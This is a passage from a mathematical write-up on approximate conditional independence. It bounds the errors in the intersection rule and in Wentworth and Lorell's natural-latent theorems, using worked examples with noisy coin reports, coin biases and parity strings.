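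3. Going back to the true distribution multiplies each weight by at most N·p_max, which limits the growth of the conclusion's error. Multiplying the two factors gives p_max/p_min.

For the noisy copies, the bound on the factor is about 50 at a flip rate of 0.01, while the true ratio is 8.2. At a flip rate of 0.0001, the bound is about 5,000 and the true ratio is 393. If the premises and conclusion share a further condition, the same argument applies to each of its values separately, and the largest resulting ratio works for all of them.

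A bound of this type gets worse as the number of variables grows. If B and C together contain n binary variables, there are 2ⁿ pairs of joint values, and the least likely has probability at most 1/2ⁿ. Someone who knows only p_min must use 1/p_min as the factor, which is at least 2ⁿ. With 20 variables, this factor is more than a million. The ratio p_max/p_min can be smaller, and is 1 if all pairs are equally likely.

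The true factor can also grow exponentially. Let A be a fair coin toss, and let B and C each be a group of k reports on it. Each report is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the others, so no single report is close to an exact copy of A.

| Reports in each group | Premises' summed error | Conclusion's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.997 | 12 |
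| 10 | 0.0054 | 0.99999 | 187 |
| 20 | 0.000025 | almost 1 | 40,000 |

As each group grows, it reveals the toss more reliably and leaves less for the other group to add. The premises therefore become nearly true, while the conclusion becomes almost completely false.

### Markov networks from pairwise tests

In practice, the intersection rule matters most for Markov networks, which are graphs without arrows. A common way to build one is to test each pair of variables and link them unless they are independent given all the others. Separation in the graph is then read as independence: if every path from group X to group Y passes through group Z, then X is independent of Y given Z.

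The independences read from the graph are correct for strictly positive distributions that pass the pairwise tests exactly. But going from pairs of variables to groups depends on the intersection rule, which has no finite factor. Kenig therefore concludes that small errors in the pairwise tests give no guarantee for the independences read from the graph.

Ten reports on one coin toss, each right 90% of the time, show how badly this can go. Suppose a test accepts every independence with an error below 0.01 bits:

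- The toss and any one report have a conditional mutual information of 0.0019 bits given the other nine reports, so the test accepts all ten of these independences.
- Any two reports are exactly independent given the toss and the other reports, so the test accepts these as well.

All 55 pairs pass, so the network has no links. According to the graph, the toss is independent of the ten reports together, but they share 0.997 bits with it. A stricter test also fails once there are enough reports. With 20 reports, the error for each report falls to 0.0000084 bits, while the error in the graph's conclusion rises to 0.99999 bits.

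The pairwise statements mention every variable, but the n/2 bound for such premises covers only conclusions that follow for all distributions. Three exact copies of a coin toss satisfy every pairwise statement but are still dependent, so the conclusions drawn from the graph don't follow for all distributions. If we tested independence between whole groups of variables directly, the n/2 bound would apply to anything the results imply without the intersection rule, which d-separation in a Bayesian network never needs.

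Variable selection can run into the same problem. *High-dimensional Statistical Inference and Variable Selection Using Sufficient Dimension Association* (2024) considers tests of whether an outcome is independent of one predictor given all the others. It uses the intersection rule, which holds if the joint density is positive and continuous, to conclude that the outcome is jointly independent of all the predictors dropped by these tests, given the rest. If the toss is the outcome and the reports are the predictors, approximate tests drop every report, although together the reports predict the toss almost perfectly.

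The rule also guarantees that a variable has only one Markov boundary, as Boege notes. A Markov boundary is a smallest set of other variables that makes the variable independent of all the rest. With 20 reports, the toss's exact boundary contains all of them. But given any ten reports, the other ten add only 0.0027 bits of information about the toss, so an approximate test with a threshold of 0.01 bits would accept any of the 184,756 sets of ten.

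## A latent readable from every single observable: more observables do no harm

Twenty noisy reports on one coin toss are independent given the toss, so the toss accounts for everything they have in common. Any ten of the reports reveal the toss almost perfectly. Together, these two properties made the intersection rule fail, but they also make the toss a good summary of the reports.

Wentworth and Lorell study such summaries in general. Their observables are variables X₁,…,Xₙ that someone can measure. A latent is a further variable that a model adds to explain them. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

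- Mediation: the observables are independent of one another given the latent.
- Single-observable redundancy: each observable alone determines the latent.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, with the detailed states of separate chunks of the gas as the observables. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent, because the molecules move chaotically. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

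Many systems have no natural latent. With two observables, an exact one requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂) and the observables are independent given this common value. Two letters with the same date but otherwise unrelated text meet this requirement, with the date as the latent. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias do not meet it, because they are dependent through the bias but neither flip determines anything about the other.

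### A mediator determines every redundant latent

In the main theorem, Λ and Λ′ are latents over the same observables. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies single-observable redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The reason is that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ′, so they share it. They share nothing beyond what Λ accounts for, so Λ must determine Λ′ too.

In the gas, the temperature and pressure together are a mediator, and "the temperature is above 50°C" is a redundant latent. The mediator determines the redundant latent, as the theorem requires, and would still do so if it also included the result of an unrelated die roll.

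A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to compare the concepts of two agents, such as a human and an AI system. The agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to the observables, but each has their own latent, and in each agent's model the observables are independent given that latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any such latent Bob might use.

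Alice can get this guarantee only if her latent is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is single-observable redundancy. This is because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could equally use X₂. The same argument works with errors, so if every mediator leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then X₁ and X₂ each do too.

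### The bound for two observables

The error of "X₁ determines Λ′" is the entropy H(Λ′|X₁), as for a functional dependency in a database. The claim to prove is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The proof has three steps:

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ removes and the part that remains: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁Λ). The remaining part is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because knowing Λ as well cannot increase uncertainty on average.
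2. Add X₂ next to Λ′ and apply the chain rule: I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂Λ).
3. The last term cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once X₂ is known, so it is at most H(Λ′|X₂).

This inequality appeared earlier, under other names, as the first step in proving the six-variable inequality with coefficients 3 and 2. It holds for every polymatroid and for alphabets of any size.

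None of the three terms in the bound can have a coefficient below 1. Let Λ be constant, let X₁ and X₂ be independent rare events with entropy ε each, and let Λ′ be the pair (X₁,X₂). Mediation then holds exactly, each observable leaves ε bits of Λ′ unknown, and H(Λ′|Λ) = 2ε, which equals the bound. If Λ is still constant but X₁, X₂ and Λ′ are all copies of one coin toss, only the mediation term is non-zero, and H(Λ′|Λ) again equals the bound.

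Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with graphs. They start from X₁ ← Λ → X₂, whose error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), and attach one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂. They prove in an appendix lemma that attaching the copy to X₁ adds at most H(Λ′|X₁) to the graph's error, and attaching the copy to X₂ adds at most H(Λ′|X₂). Removing X₁ and X₂ leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, in which the two copies of Λ′ are independent given Λ. Identical copies can be independent given Λ only if Λ determines Λ′, and the error of this graph is H(Λ′|Λ).

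### Any two observables will do

The theorem allows any number of observables, but the proof uses only two. We can pick any pair Xᵢ and Xⱼ and ignore the others:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|Λ) + H(Λ′|Xᵢ) + H(Λ′|Xⱼ).

Wentworth and Lorell write the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is an upper limit on each observable's redundancy error. The number of observables does not appear because only two redundancy errors enter the bound, even when there are a thousand observables. A new observable adds more pairs to choose from, so the best available bound cannot get worse.

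One observable would not be enough. Suppose X₁ and Λ′ are the same coin toss and Λ is constant. Mediation holds trivially because there is only one observable, and X₁ determines Λ′, but Λ carries no information about Λ′.

Using all the observables at once gives a better bound than the best pair guarantees. Write rᵢ for H(Λ′|Xᵢ). Given Λ, each observable provides at least H(Λ′|Λ) − rᵢ bits of information about Λ′. If the observables are exactly independent given Λ, these amounts can add up to at most H(Λ′|Λ), the whole uncertainty about Λ′. If they are only approximately independent, the sum can exceed that by at most ε_med. So

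n·H(Λ′|Λ) − (r₁ + … + rₙ) ≤ H(Λ′|Λ) + ε_med,

and therefore

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (ε_med + r₁ + … + rₙ) / (n − 1).

For n = 2, this is the earlier bound. If mediation is exact and every rᵢ is ε, the bound falls from 2ε with two observables to 1.01ε with 101. It never falls below ε, because the average redundancy error does not shrink as n grows.

### Mediation errors add up

The number of observables can still enter through ε_med. Mediation is a Bayesian network with an arrow from Λ to each observable, so its error is a sum with one term per observable after X₁:

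ε_med = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(X₃;X₁X₂|Λ) + … + I(Xₙ;X₁…Xₙ₋₁|Λ).

If each term is ε, the total is (n − 1)ε. Substituting this total into ε_med + 2ε_red gives a bound that grows with n, although n does not appear in the formula.

For the chosen pair Xᵢ and Xⱼ, with i < j, we need to bound only I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|Λ). This is at most the term for Xⱼ, because Xᵢ is one of the earlier observables in that term. The mediation part of the bound is therefore at most ε, however many observables there are.

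Take 100 chunks of gas in a row. Suppose each shares 0.01 bits with the chunk before it that the temperature does not explain, and nothing more with chunks further back. Suppose also that each chunk leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about some redundant latent. The mediation error is then 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 bits in total, and the bounds are:

| What enters the bound | Mediation part | Redundancy part | Bound on H(Λ′\|Λ), in bits |
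|---|---|---|---|
| Total mediation error, two redundancy errors | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Two neighbouring chunks | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All 100 chunks, divided by n − 1 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0201 |

Two chunks from opposite ends of the row do even better than neighbours, because they share almost nothing beyond the temperature.

### Agreement about the observables

Small errors in mediation and redundancy cause only small errors in translation, but small disagreements about the observables can cause larger ones. According to the discussion under the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, the theorems are not always robust when Alice and Bob agree only approximately.

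To see how this can fail, suppose Alice believes that X₁ and X₂ are always copies of one random string of 1,000 bits. Her latent is that string, and it is exactly natural. Bob believes the same, except that with probability 0.01 the two strings are independent. The KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is only 0.0145 bits. Bob's latent is the common string when there is one, and the marker "unrelated" otherwise. This latent is an exact mediator in his model.

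When the marker appears, Bob's latent gives no information about X₁, the string that Alice uses as her latent. In his model, it leaves on average 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 bits of uncertainty about X₁. With strings of a million bits, it would leave 10,000 bits for the same disagreement of 0.0145 bits. Alphabet size doesn't affect the theorem's factor, but it can greatly increase the remaining uncertainty when the two agents' distributions differ.

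### Grouping noisy observables

Single-observable redundancy is a strong requirement. Let Λ′ be a fair bit, and let each observable be a copy of it with an independent 10% chance of error. One observable leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so two give a bound of 0.938 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because Λ′ has only 1 bit of entropy. With 50 observables, dividing by n − 1 lowers the bound to 0.479 bits.

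Splitting the observables into two groups and treating each group as one large observable works far better. The proof does not require X₁ and X₂ to be single measurements, so it applies unchanged. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a forum post with a short algebraic proof, states the theorem for any two disjoint groups of observables.

A batch reveals Λ′ at least as well as its majority vote does. If mediation is exact, the bound is therefore at most twice the uncertainty that one majority vote leaves:

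| Observables per batch | Chance that the majority is wrong | Uncertainty left by one batch, at most (bits) | Bound from two batches (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.071 | 0.142 |
| 9 | 0.089% | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 25 | 0.000016% | 0.0000039 | 0.0000078 |

With batches of 25, every exact mediator determines the bit almost perfectly, although no single observable comes close to doing so.

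Larger batches can have a larger mediation error. If each observable adds at most δ to the mediation error, two batches of k observables can share up to kδ bits that Λ does not explain. For δ = 0.0001, batches of 25 give a bound of about 0.0025 bits, nearly all of it from mediation. Batches of 19 give a slightly lower bound, about 0.0021 bits. Beyond 19, the extra mediation error outweighs the gain in redundancy.

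The bound also depends on how we divide the observables into batches. In the row of 100 gas chunks, the left and right halves touch at one boundary, so they share only 0.01 bits beyond the temperature. If we instead put the odd-numbered chunks in one batch and the even-numbered chunks in the other, all 99 boundaries would lie between them, and the two batches could share close to 0.99 bits. Dependence within a batch doesn't affect the bound, so observables that depend on each other belong in the same batch.

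For a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times, Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables, because they say their bound otherwise "scales with the number n of observables". But the bound in the same paper, ε_med + 2ε_red, has no factor of n. The remark seems to be left over from their March 2025 version, where it appears word for word. That version required only that the latent be recoverable when any one observable is missing.

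The advice is still sound under single-observable redundancy, but for a different reason. One roll provides very little information about the bias, so the condition fails badly for single rolls, whether there are two or a thousand.

### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Even a large batch of flips cannot determine the bias exactly, because the bias is a real number and the batch has finitely many outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell's example therefore uses a coarser latent. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

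The observables X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. Λ is the coin's bias, which mediates exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. Λ′ is the median of the first batch. The theorem requires only that Λ′ be redundant, so it applies even though Λ′ is not a natural latent: the batches remain dependent once we know which side the coin favours.

The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, unless the bias is close to one half. To measure the remaining uncertainty, Wentworth and Lorell compute the probability of each median given the number of heads in the second batch, then average the entropy over all 1,001 possible counts, which gives 0.058 bits.

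A rough estimate gives almost the same number. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03. The median is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that range the median has about 1 bit of entropy, so its average entropy is about 0.06 bits.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits. This counts a redundancy error of 0.058 for each batch, although the first batch has none. With separate errors, as in the inequality for two observables, the bound is

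H(median|bias) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits. This is a factor of about √2 below the bound because the second batch gives only a noisy estimate of the bias.

Single flips would not have given a useful bound here. One flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which side the coin favours, so two flips give a bound of 1.62 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of entropy in the quantity being bounded.

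A more detailed latent needs larger batches. Suppose Λ′ is whichever of ten equal ranges contains the first batch's share of heads. Two batches can now fall on opposite sides of any of nine boundaries, and the redundancy error rises to roughly 0.44 bits, out of 3.3 bits in the latent. The error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so batches of 4,000 flips halve it and batches of 100,000 reduce it to about 0.04 bits.

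## A latent readable from all observables but one: the error can grow n − 1 times

A coin's bias fails single-observable redundancy because one flip isn't enough to estimate it well. But a thousand flips together give a good estimate, and ignoring any one of them barely changes it. Wentworth and Lorell's first account of natural latents, the 2023 post *Natural Latents: The Math*, uses this weaker property, that the latent can be estimated from all the observables but one.

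Write X for all n observables together and X₋ᵢ for all of them except Xᵢ. A latent Λ′ satisfies leave-one-out redundancy if, for every i, Λ′ is independent of Xᵢ given X₋ᵢ. The error of each of these n statements is

I(Λ′;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ),

the information that the last observable adds about Λ′ once all the others are known.

The condition suits averages and other statistics of a large sample. For example, we can't determine a town's average height from one resident, but a sample of 999 residents gives almost the same estimate as a sample of 1,000. Any latent that satisfies single-observable redundancy also satisfies this weaker condition, because I(Λ′;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) is at most H(Λ′|Xⱼ) for any other observable Xⱼ.

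### The theorem for n observables

The theorem in the 2023 post has three premises:

- Λ satisfies mediation.
- Λ′ satisfies leave-one-out redundancy.
- Λ′ is independent of Λ given X.

The conclusion is that X is independent of Λ′ given Λ, which means that Λ′ provides no information about the observables beyond what Λ provides. The error in this conclusion is I(X;Λ′|Λ).

This is weaker than saying that Λ determines Λ′, because Λ′ may contain noise that has nothing to do with the observables. In the post's example, one latent is a coin's bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day. If X nearly determines Λ′, there is little room for such noise, and

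H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ′|X).

The third premise rules out cases like the following, where the two latents together reveal an observable that neither reveals alone. Suppose X₁ and Λ are independent fair coin tosses, Λ′ records whether they differ, and the other observables are constant. Mediation holds, and so does leave-one-out redundancy, because Λ′ is independent of X. But once we know Λ, Λ′ reveals X₁, so the conclusion fails by 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by resampling Λ′ from its distribution given X, without using Λ. The redundancy errors stay the same, because they depend only on the joint distribution of Λ′ and X.

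The post gives a version of the theorem for approximate premises, but calls its error bound "somewhat unimpressive, since it scales with the system size". The proof adds up the errors of several graphs, and this sum can overstate the true error. To find out how much the true error grows, we need a second measure of dependence among n variables.

### Two measures of dependence

The total correlation (TC) of n variables is

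TC(X) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X).

Total correlation is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one in which the variables are independent but keep their individual distributions. The error of mediation is therefore the total correlation given Λ, written TC(X|Λ).

The dual total correlation (DTC) is

DTC(X) = H(X) − [H(X₁|X₋₁) + … + H(Xₙ|X₋ₙ)].

Each term in the brackets is the uncertainty about one variable that remains when all the others are known. DTC is the joint entropy minus the sum of these terms. *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes* (2018) points out that DTC, unlike TC, is not the divergence from the true distribution to a product of this kind.

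TC and DTC are both zero exactly when the variables are independent. For two variables, both equal the mutual information. For more variables they can be far apart:

| 20 variables | TC, in bits | DTC, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one coin toss | 19 | 1 |
| Reports on one toss, each right 90% of the time | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Fair bits, random except that the number of ones is even | 1 | 19 |

The limit on the gap is a factor of n − 1 in either direction. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, proves this in three steps:

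1. Adding the two definitions cancels H(X) and leaves TC(X) + DTC(X) = I(X₁;X₋₁) + … + I(Xₙ;X₋ₙ).
2. By the chain rule, TC(X) = I(X₂;X₁) + I(X₃;X₁X₂) + … + I(Xₙ;X₋ₙ). No term is negative, so TC(X) is at least the last one. We can put any variable last, so TC(X) ≥ I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ) for every i.
3. The right-hand side in step 1 is therefore at most n·TC(X). Subtracting TC(X) from both sides gives DTC(X) ≤ (n − 1)·TC(X).

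A similar argument with the roles exchanged gives TC(X) ≤ (n − 1)·DTC(X). Both inequalities also hold given Λ, because conditional TC and DTC are averages over the values of Λ.

### Deriving the bound

DTC matters here because it changes in a simple way when we learn a latent. Learning Λ′ lowers H(X) by I(X;Λ′), and it lowers each private part H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) by I(Xᵢ;Λ′|X₋ᵢ). Hence

DTC(X) − DTC(X|Λ′) = I(X;Λ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ′|X₋ᵢ).

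This identity appears in *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017), a paper on ergodic theory. The sum on the right equals the summed error of leave-one-out redundancy.

The identity also gives the amount of information an exact natural latent contains about X under the weaker definition. Mediation makes DTC(X|Λ′) zero, and leave-one-out redundancy makes the sum zero, so I(X;Λ′) = DTC(X). For the 20 reports in the table, the toss is approximately a natural latent, and DTC is close to the toss's 1 bit.

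The bound for the theorem is a derivation from this identity, not a published result. It takes three steps:

1. Condition every term on Λ. Since DTC(X|ΛΛ′) is never negative, I(X;Λ′|Λ) ≤ DTC(X|Λ) + Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ′|X₋ᵢΛ).
2. Remove Λ from the terms in the sum. By the chain rule, I(Xᵢ;Λ′|X₋ᵢΛ) is at most I(XᵢΛ;Λ′|X₋ᵢ), which equals I(Xᵢ;Λ′|X₋ᵢ) + I(Λ;Λ′|X). The third premise makes the last term zero.
3. Replace DTC(X|Λ) with (n − 1)·TC(X|Λ), which is at least as large.

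The result is

I(X;Λ′|Λ) ≤ DTC(X|Λ) + Σᵢ I(Λ′;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) ≤ (n − 1)·TC(X|Λ) + Σᵢ I(Λ′;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ).

If the third premise is off by η, step 2 adds at most η to each of the n terms, so the bound rises by at most nη.

The derivation uses only the Shannon inequalities, so it holds for every polymatroid and every alphabet size. When the premises are exact, the right-hand side is zero, which proves the exact theorem for any number of observables. The factor n − 1 is 1 when n = 2, so the growth begins with the third observable.

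The redundancy errors need a coefficient of at least 1. Suppose the observables are independent coin tosses, Λ is constant and Λ′ is a copy of X₁. Then the only nonzero error among the premises is I(Λ′;X₁|X₋₁) = 1 bit, and the error in the conclusion is also 1 bit. The remaining question is whether the mediation error needs a coefficient of n − 1.

### Parity makes the growth real

Let the observables be n fair bits that are random except that the number of ones is even. Any n − 1 of them are independent, and together they determine the last one. Storage systems use the same arrangement to rebuild a failed disk from the remaining disks.

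Let Λ be constant and let Λ′ be the whole string X. The errors are:

- Mediation: the bits have n bits of entropy separately and n − 1 together, so TC(X|Λ) = 1 bit.
- Leave-one-out redundancy: n − 1 of the bits already determine the whole string, so every error is zero.
- The third premise holds exactly, because X determines Λ′.
- The conclusion: Λ reveals nothing and Λ′ reveals everything, so I(X;Λ′|Λ) = H(X) = n − 1 bits.

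With 101 observables, one bit of error in the premises becomes 100 bits in the conclusion. No proof could lower the factor of n − 1, so the error factor of this implication is exactly n − 1 when the third premise holds exactly.

The example also undermines Wentworth and Lorell's intended use of the theorem, which is to show that two natural latents carry the same information about the observables. The string X is an exact natural latent under the weaker definition, because the observables are trivially independent given X. The constant Λ is an approximate one, with a mediation error of 1 bit and no redundancy error. Yet X contains all the information about the observables, while Λ contains none.

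Splitting the observables into two halves doesn't make the theorem apply here. One half of a 100-bit string leaves 49 bits of the other half unknown, so Λ′ fails the redundancy condition for halves.

*Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* shows that n variables with q values each have a DTC of at most (n − 1)·log q. The parity string reaches this limit for q = 2, so parity is also the worst case for binary observables by this measure.

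### Small errors and small alphabets

The same growth occurs when the premises are nearly exact, not only when their error is 1 bit, which is large for a binary variable. With probability 1 − δ, let all the observables be 0. Otherwise, let them be a random string with an even number of ones, as before. Let Λ record which of the two cases occurred, and let Λ′ be X again.

A string of zeros also has an even number of ones, so any n − 1 bits still determine the last, and all redundancy errors are exactly zero. Given Λ, the bits are dependent only in the second case, which gives

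TC(X|Λ) = δ, and I(X;Λ′|Λ) = (n − 1)·δ.

The error in the conclusion is n − 1 times the mediation error for every positive δ. With 101 observables and δ = 0.0001, a mediation error of 0.0001 bits becomes an error of 0.01 bits in the conclusion. The observables and Λ are all binary, and only Λ′ has many values, so restricting the observables and Λ to small alphabets does not prevent this growth.

The alphabet does matter if Λ has to be constant. The observables must then be nearly independent without any help from a latent, and they can no longer share a common signal for free. One solution is to make that signal negligible next to the rest of the content. Replace each bit with a number from 0 to q − 1, so that the numbers are random except that their sum is a multiple of q. Show these numbers with probability δ, and a blank in every position otherwise. With h(δ) for the entropy of the choice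 between the two cases, the mediation error and the conclusion's error are

TC(X) = δ·log q + (n − 1)·h(δ), and I(X;Λ′) = (n − 1)·δ·log q + h(δ).

As q grows, the terms with h(δ) become negligible and the ratio approaches n − 1. With 11 observables, δ = 0.000001, and numbers of 10,000 bits each, the mediation error is 0.0102 bits and the conclusion's error is 0.100 bits, a ratio of 9.8.

For a constant Λ and a fixed alphabet, the largest possible ratio seems to be unknown. The conclusion can hold even when DTC is large. Suppose the number of ones among 101 bits is even with probability 60%, and the string is otherwise random. TC is then 0.029 bits and DTC is 100 times as large, at 2.9 bits. Every string has positive probability, so by the intersection rule, if all the leave-one-out errors of Λ′ are exactly zero, then Λ′ is independent of X and the conclusion holds exactly.

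Austin leaves open the related question of whether estimates for distributions with small TC or DTC improve when the variables are binary and each is almost always 0. DTC is also hard to control because it can change abruptly. Replacing the last bit of a parity string with an independent coin toss changes only one of the n observables but reduces DTC from n − 1 bits to zero.

### Quadratic growth in the single mediation errors

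The bound on DTC(X|Λ) is n − 1 times the total mediation error, which is the sum of n − 1 terms, tⱼ = I(Xⱼ;X₁…Xⱼ₋₁|Λ) for j from 2 to n. If each term is at most ε, the bound becomes (n − 1)²ε.

Keeping the parts separate gives about half of that. The chain rule splits DTC(X|Λ) into one term for each pair i < j, namely the information that Xᵢ and Xⱼ share given Λ and the other observables before Xⱼ. By weak union, this is at most tⱼ. There are j − 1 such pairs for each j, so

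DTC(X|Λ) ≤ t₂ + 2·t₃ + … + (n − 1)·tₙ.

If every part is at most ε, the right-hand side is at most n(n − 1)/2 · ε, which is 4,950ε for 100 observables.

This bound can't be improved either. For each j from 2 to n, we make a separate random string of j bits with an even number of ones and give one bit to each of the first j observables. In each string, only the last bit is predictable from the earlier ones, so every tⱼ is 1 bit when Λ is constant. If Λ′ is again X, all the leave-one-out errors are zero, but the conclusion's error is the strings' total information, 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 bits. Showing the strings only with probability δ, as before, multiplies all these errors by δ.

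The growth is therefore linear in n relative to the total mediation error, and quadratic relative to the largest part of that error. Neither kind of growth occurred under single-observable redundancy, because two observables were enough to prove the result.

### Drawing a coin's bias from the flips

The error grows much less for coin flips than for parity strings. Let a coin's bias Λ be uniform on [0, 1], and let X be n flips of that coin. Mediation is exact, so the factor n − 1 multiplies zero and only the redundancy errors remain.

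For Λ′, Wentworth and Lorell suggest a bias drawn at random from its posterior distribution given the flips. This draw has the same joint distribution with the flips as the true bias does. Each leave-one-out error is therefore the information that one flip adds about the bias once the other n − 1 are known.

For large n the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to 1/n. The last flip reduces the variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n, and so adds about

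½·log(n/(n − 1)) ≈ 0.72/n bits.

The sum of the n errors levels off at about 0.72 bits as the number of flips grows. An exact calculation gives 0.60 bits for 10 flips, 0.70 for 100 and 0.72 for 1,000.

The true error in the conclusion, I(X;Λ′|Λ), is about 0.5 bits, slightly below the bound of 0.72. Given the true bias Λ, the estimate from the flips differs from Λ by a random amount, and the posterior draw Λ′ differs from the estimate by another random amount with the same variance. A normal signal with noise of equal variance carries ½·log 2 = 0.5 bits.

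The half-bit error doesn't shrink as the number of flips grows, but the latent contains more information. A thousand flips share 4.4 bits with the drawn bias and a million share 9.4 bits, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of that information.

Other latents over the same flips behave very differently. The table is for 1,001 flips, with the true bias as Λ and errors in bits:

| Λ′ | Each leave-one-out error | Their sum | True error of the conclusion |
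|---|---|---|---|
| Bias drawn from the posterior | 0.00072 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Whether that drawn bias is above one half | 0.00002 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Whether most flips were heads | 0.0010 | 1 | 0.041 |
| Exact number of heads | 0.72 | 723 | 5.6 |

The exact number of heads badly fails the condition, even though it seems the obvious estimate of the bias. Anyone who knows the total and all the flips but one can work out the missing flip, as the post explains for the rolls of a die. The total also fails as a mediator. Given the number of heads in 1,000 flips, the flips have a TC of 4.9 bits and a DTC of 716 bits. The random draw from the posterior adds just enough noise to the total to hide any single flip.

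The majority shows the same problem on a smaller scale. One flip decides the majority only if the other 1,000 are tied, which has probability 1/1,001. The flip then supplies a full bit, so each flip's error is 1/1,001 bits and the 1,001 errors add up to exactly 1 bit. This equals the entropy of the majority, so the bound is uninformative, although the true error is only 0.041 bits. If the latent is instead whether the drawn bias is above one half, the sum falls to 0.021 bits.

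When the latent is the drawn bias, grouping the flips into two halves raises the bound from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, because each half adds 0.5 bits of information about the bias to what the other half gives. Under leave-one-out redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell's advice to split die rolls into two halves helps only if the mediation error is large enough for the factor n − 1 to matter.

### How small the single errors must be

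For the bound to approach zero as n grows, the leave-one-out errors must shrink faster than 1/n. The errors for the drawn bias shrink like 1/n, which is just too slow. If the latent is instead whether the drawn bias is above one half, each error shrinks like 1/n^1.5, so the sum of the errors shrinks like 1/√n.

The mediation error has to shrink as well. Its total must fall faster than 1/n, or its single parts faster than 1/n² if we control only the largest of them. Suppose we want to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 bits in the conclusion, and allow half of it for each condition:

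| Observables | Each leave-one-out error, at most | Total mediation error, at most | Or each part of it, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00056 | 0.00011 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.000051 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00000001 |

These requirements are hard to meet when the quantities are estimated from data. With 1,000 observables, for example, every part of the mediation error must be below a hundred-millionth of a bit.

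Discarding some observables can relax the requirement on mediation. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* proves that, for any fraction r, dropping at most rn of the variables can leave a set whose DTC is at most TC/r, where TC is that of the full set. The proof removes variables one at a time, as long as some variable shares more than TC/(rn) bits with all the others remaining. Each removal lowers the total correlation by more than TC/(rn), so the process stops before rn removals. Each remaining variable then shares at most TC/(rn) bits with the rest, and the DTC is at most the sum of these amounts, which is at most TC/r. The same proof works when every entropy is conditional on Λ.

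Suppose 1,000 flips have a total mediation error of 0.01 bits because the flips influence each other slightly. Multiplying by n − 1 gives 9.99 bits. Dropping a suitable set of at most 100 flips reduces the 9.99 bits to 0.1 bits, and we can draw Λ′ from the posterior given the remaining flips.

This works only for a latent that can still be read after many observables are dropped at once. The bias qualifies, because 900 flips estimate it nearly as well as 1,000, but the parity string doesn't. Dropping one bit makes the others independent and brings their DTC to zero, but then none of the remaining bits can be recovered from the rest. The leave-one-out errors rise from zero to 1 bit each, and the bound is n − 1 bits again.

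## Replacing a noisy latent with a cleaner one: which error measure gives a fixed constant

A bias drawn at random from its posterior distribution worked well as a latent for coin flips, but seeing every flip isn't enough to predict the draw exactly. Under leave-one-out redundancy, natural latents can contain any amount of such noise. A latent that the observables nearly determine would be easier to work with, so we need to know whether a noisy latent always has a cleaner replacement with errors of similar size.

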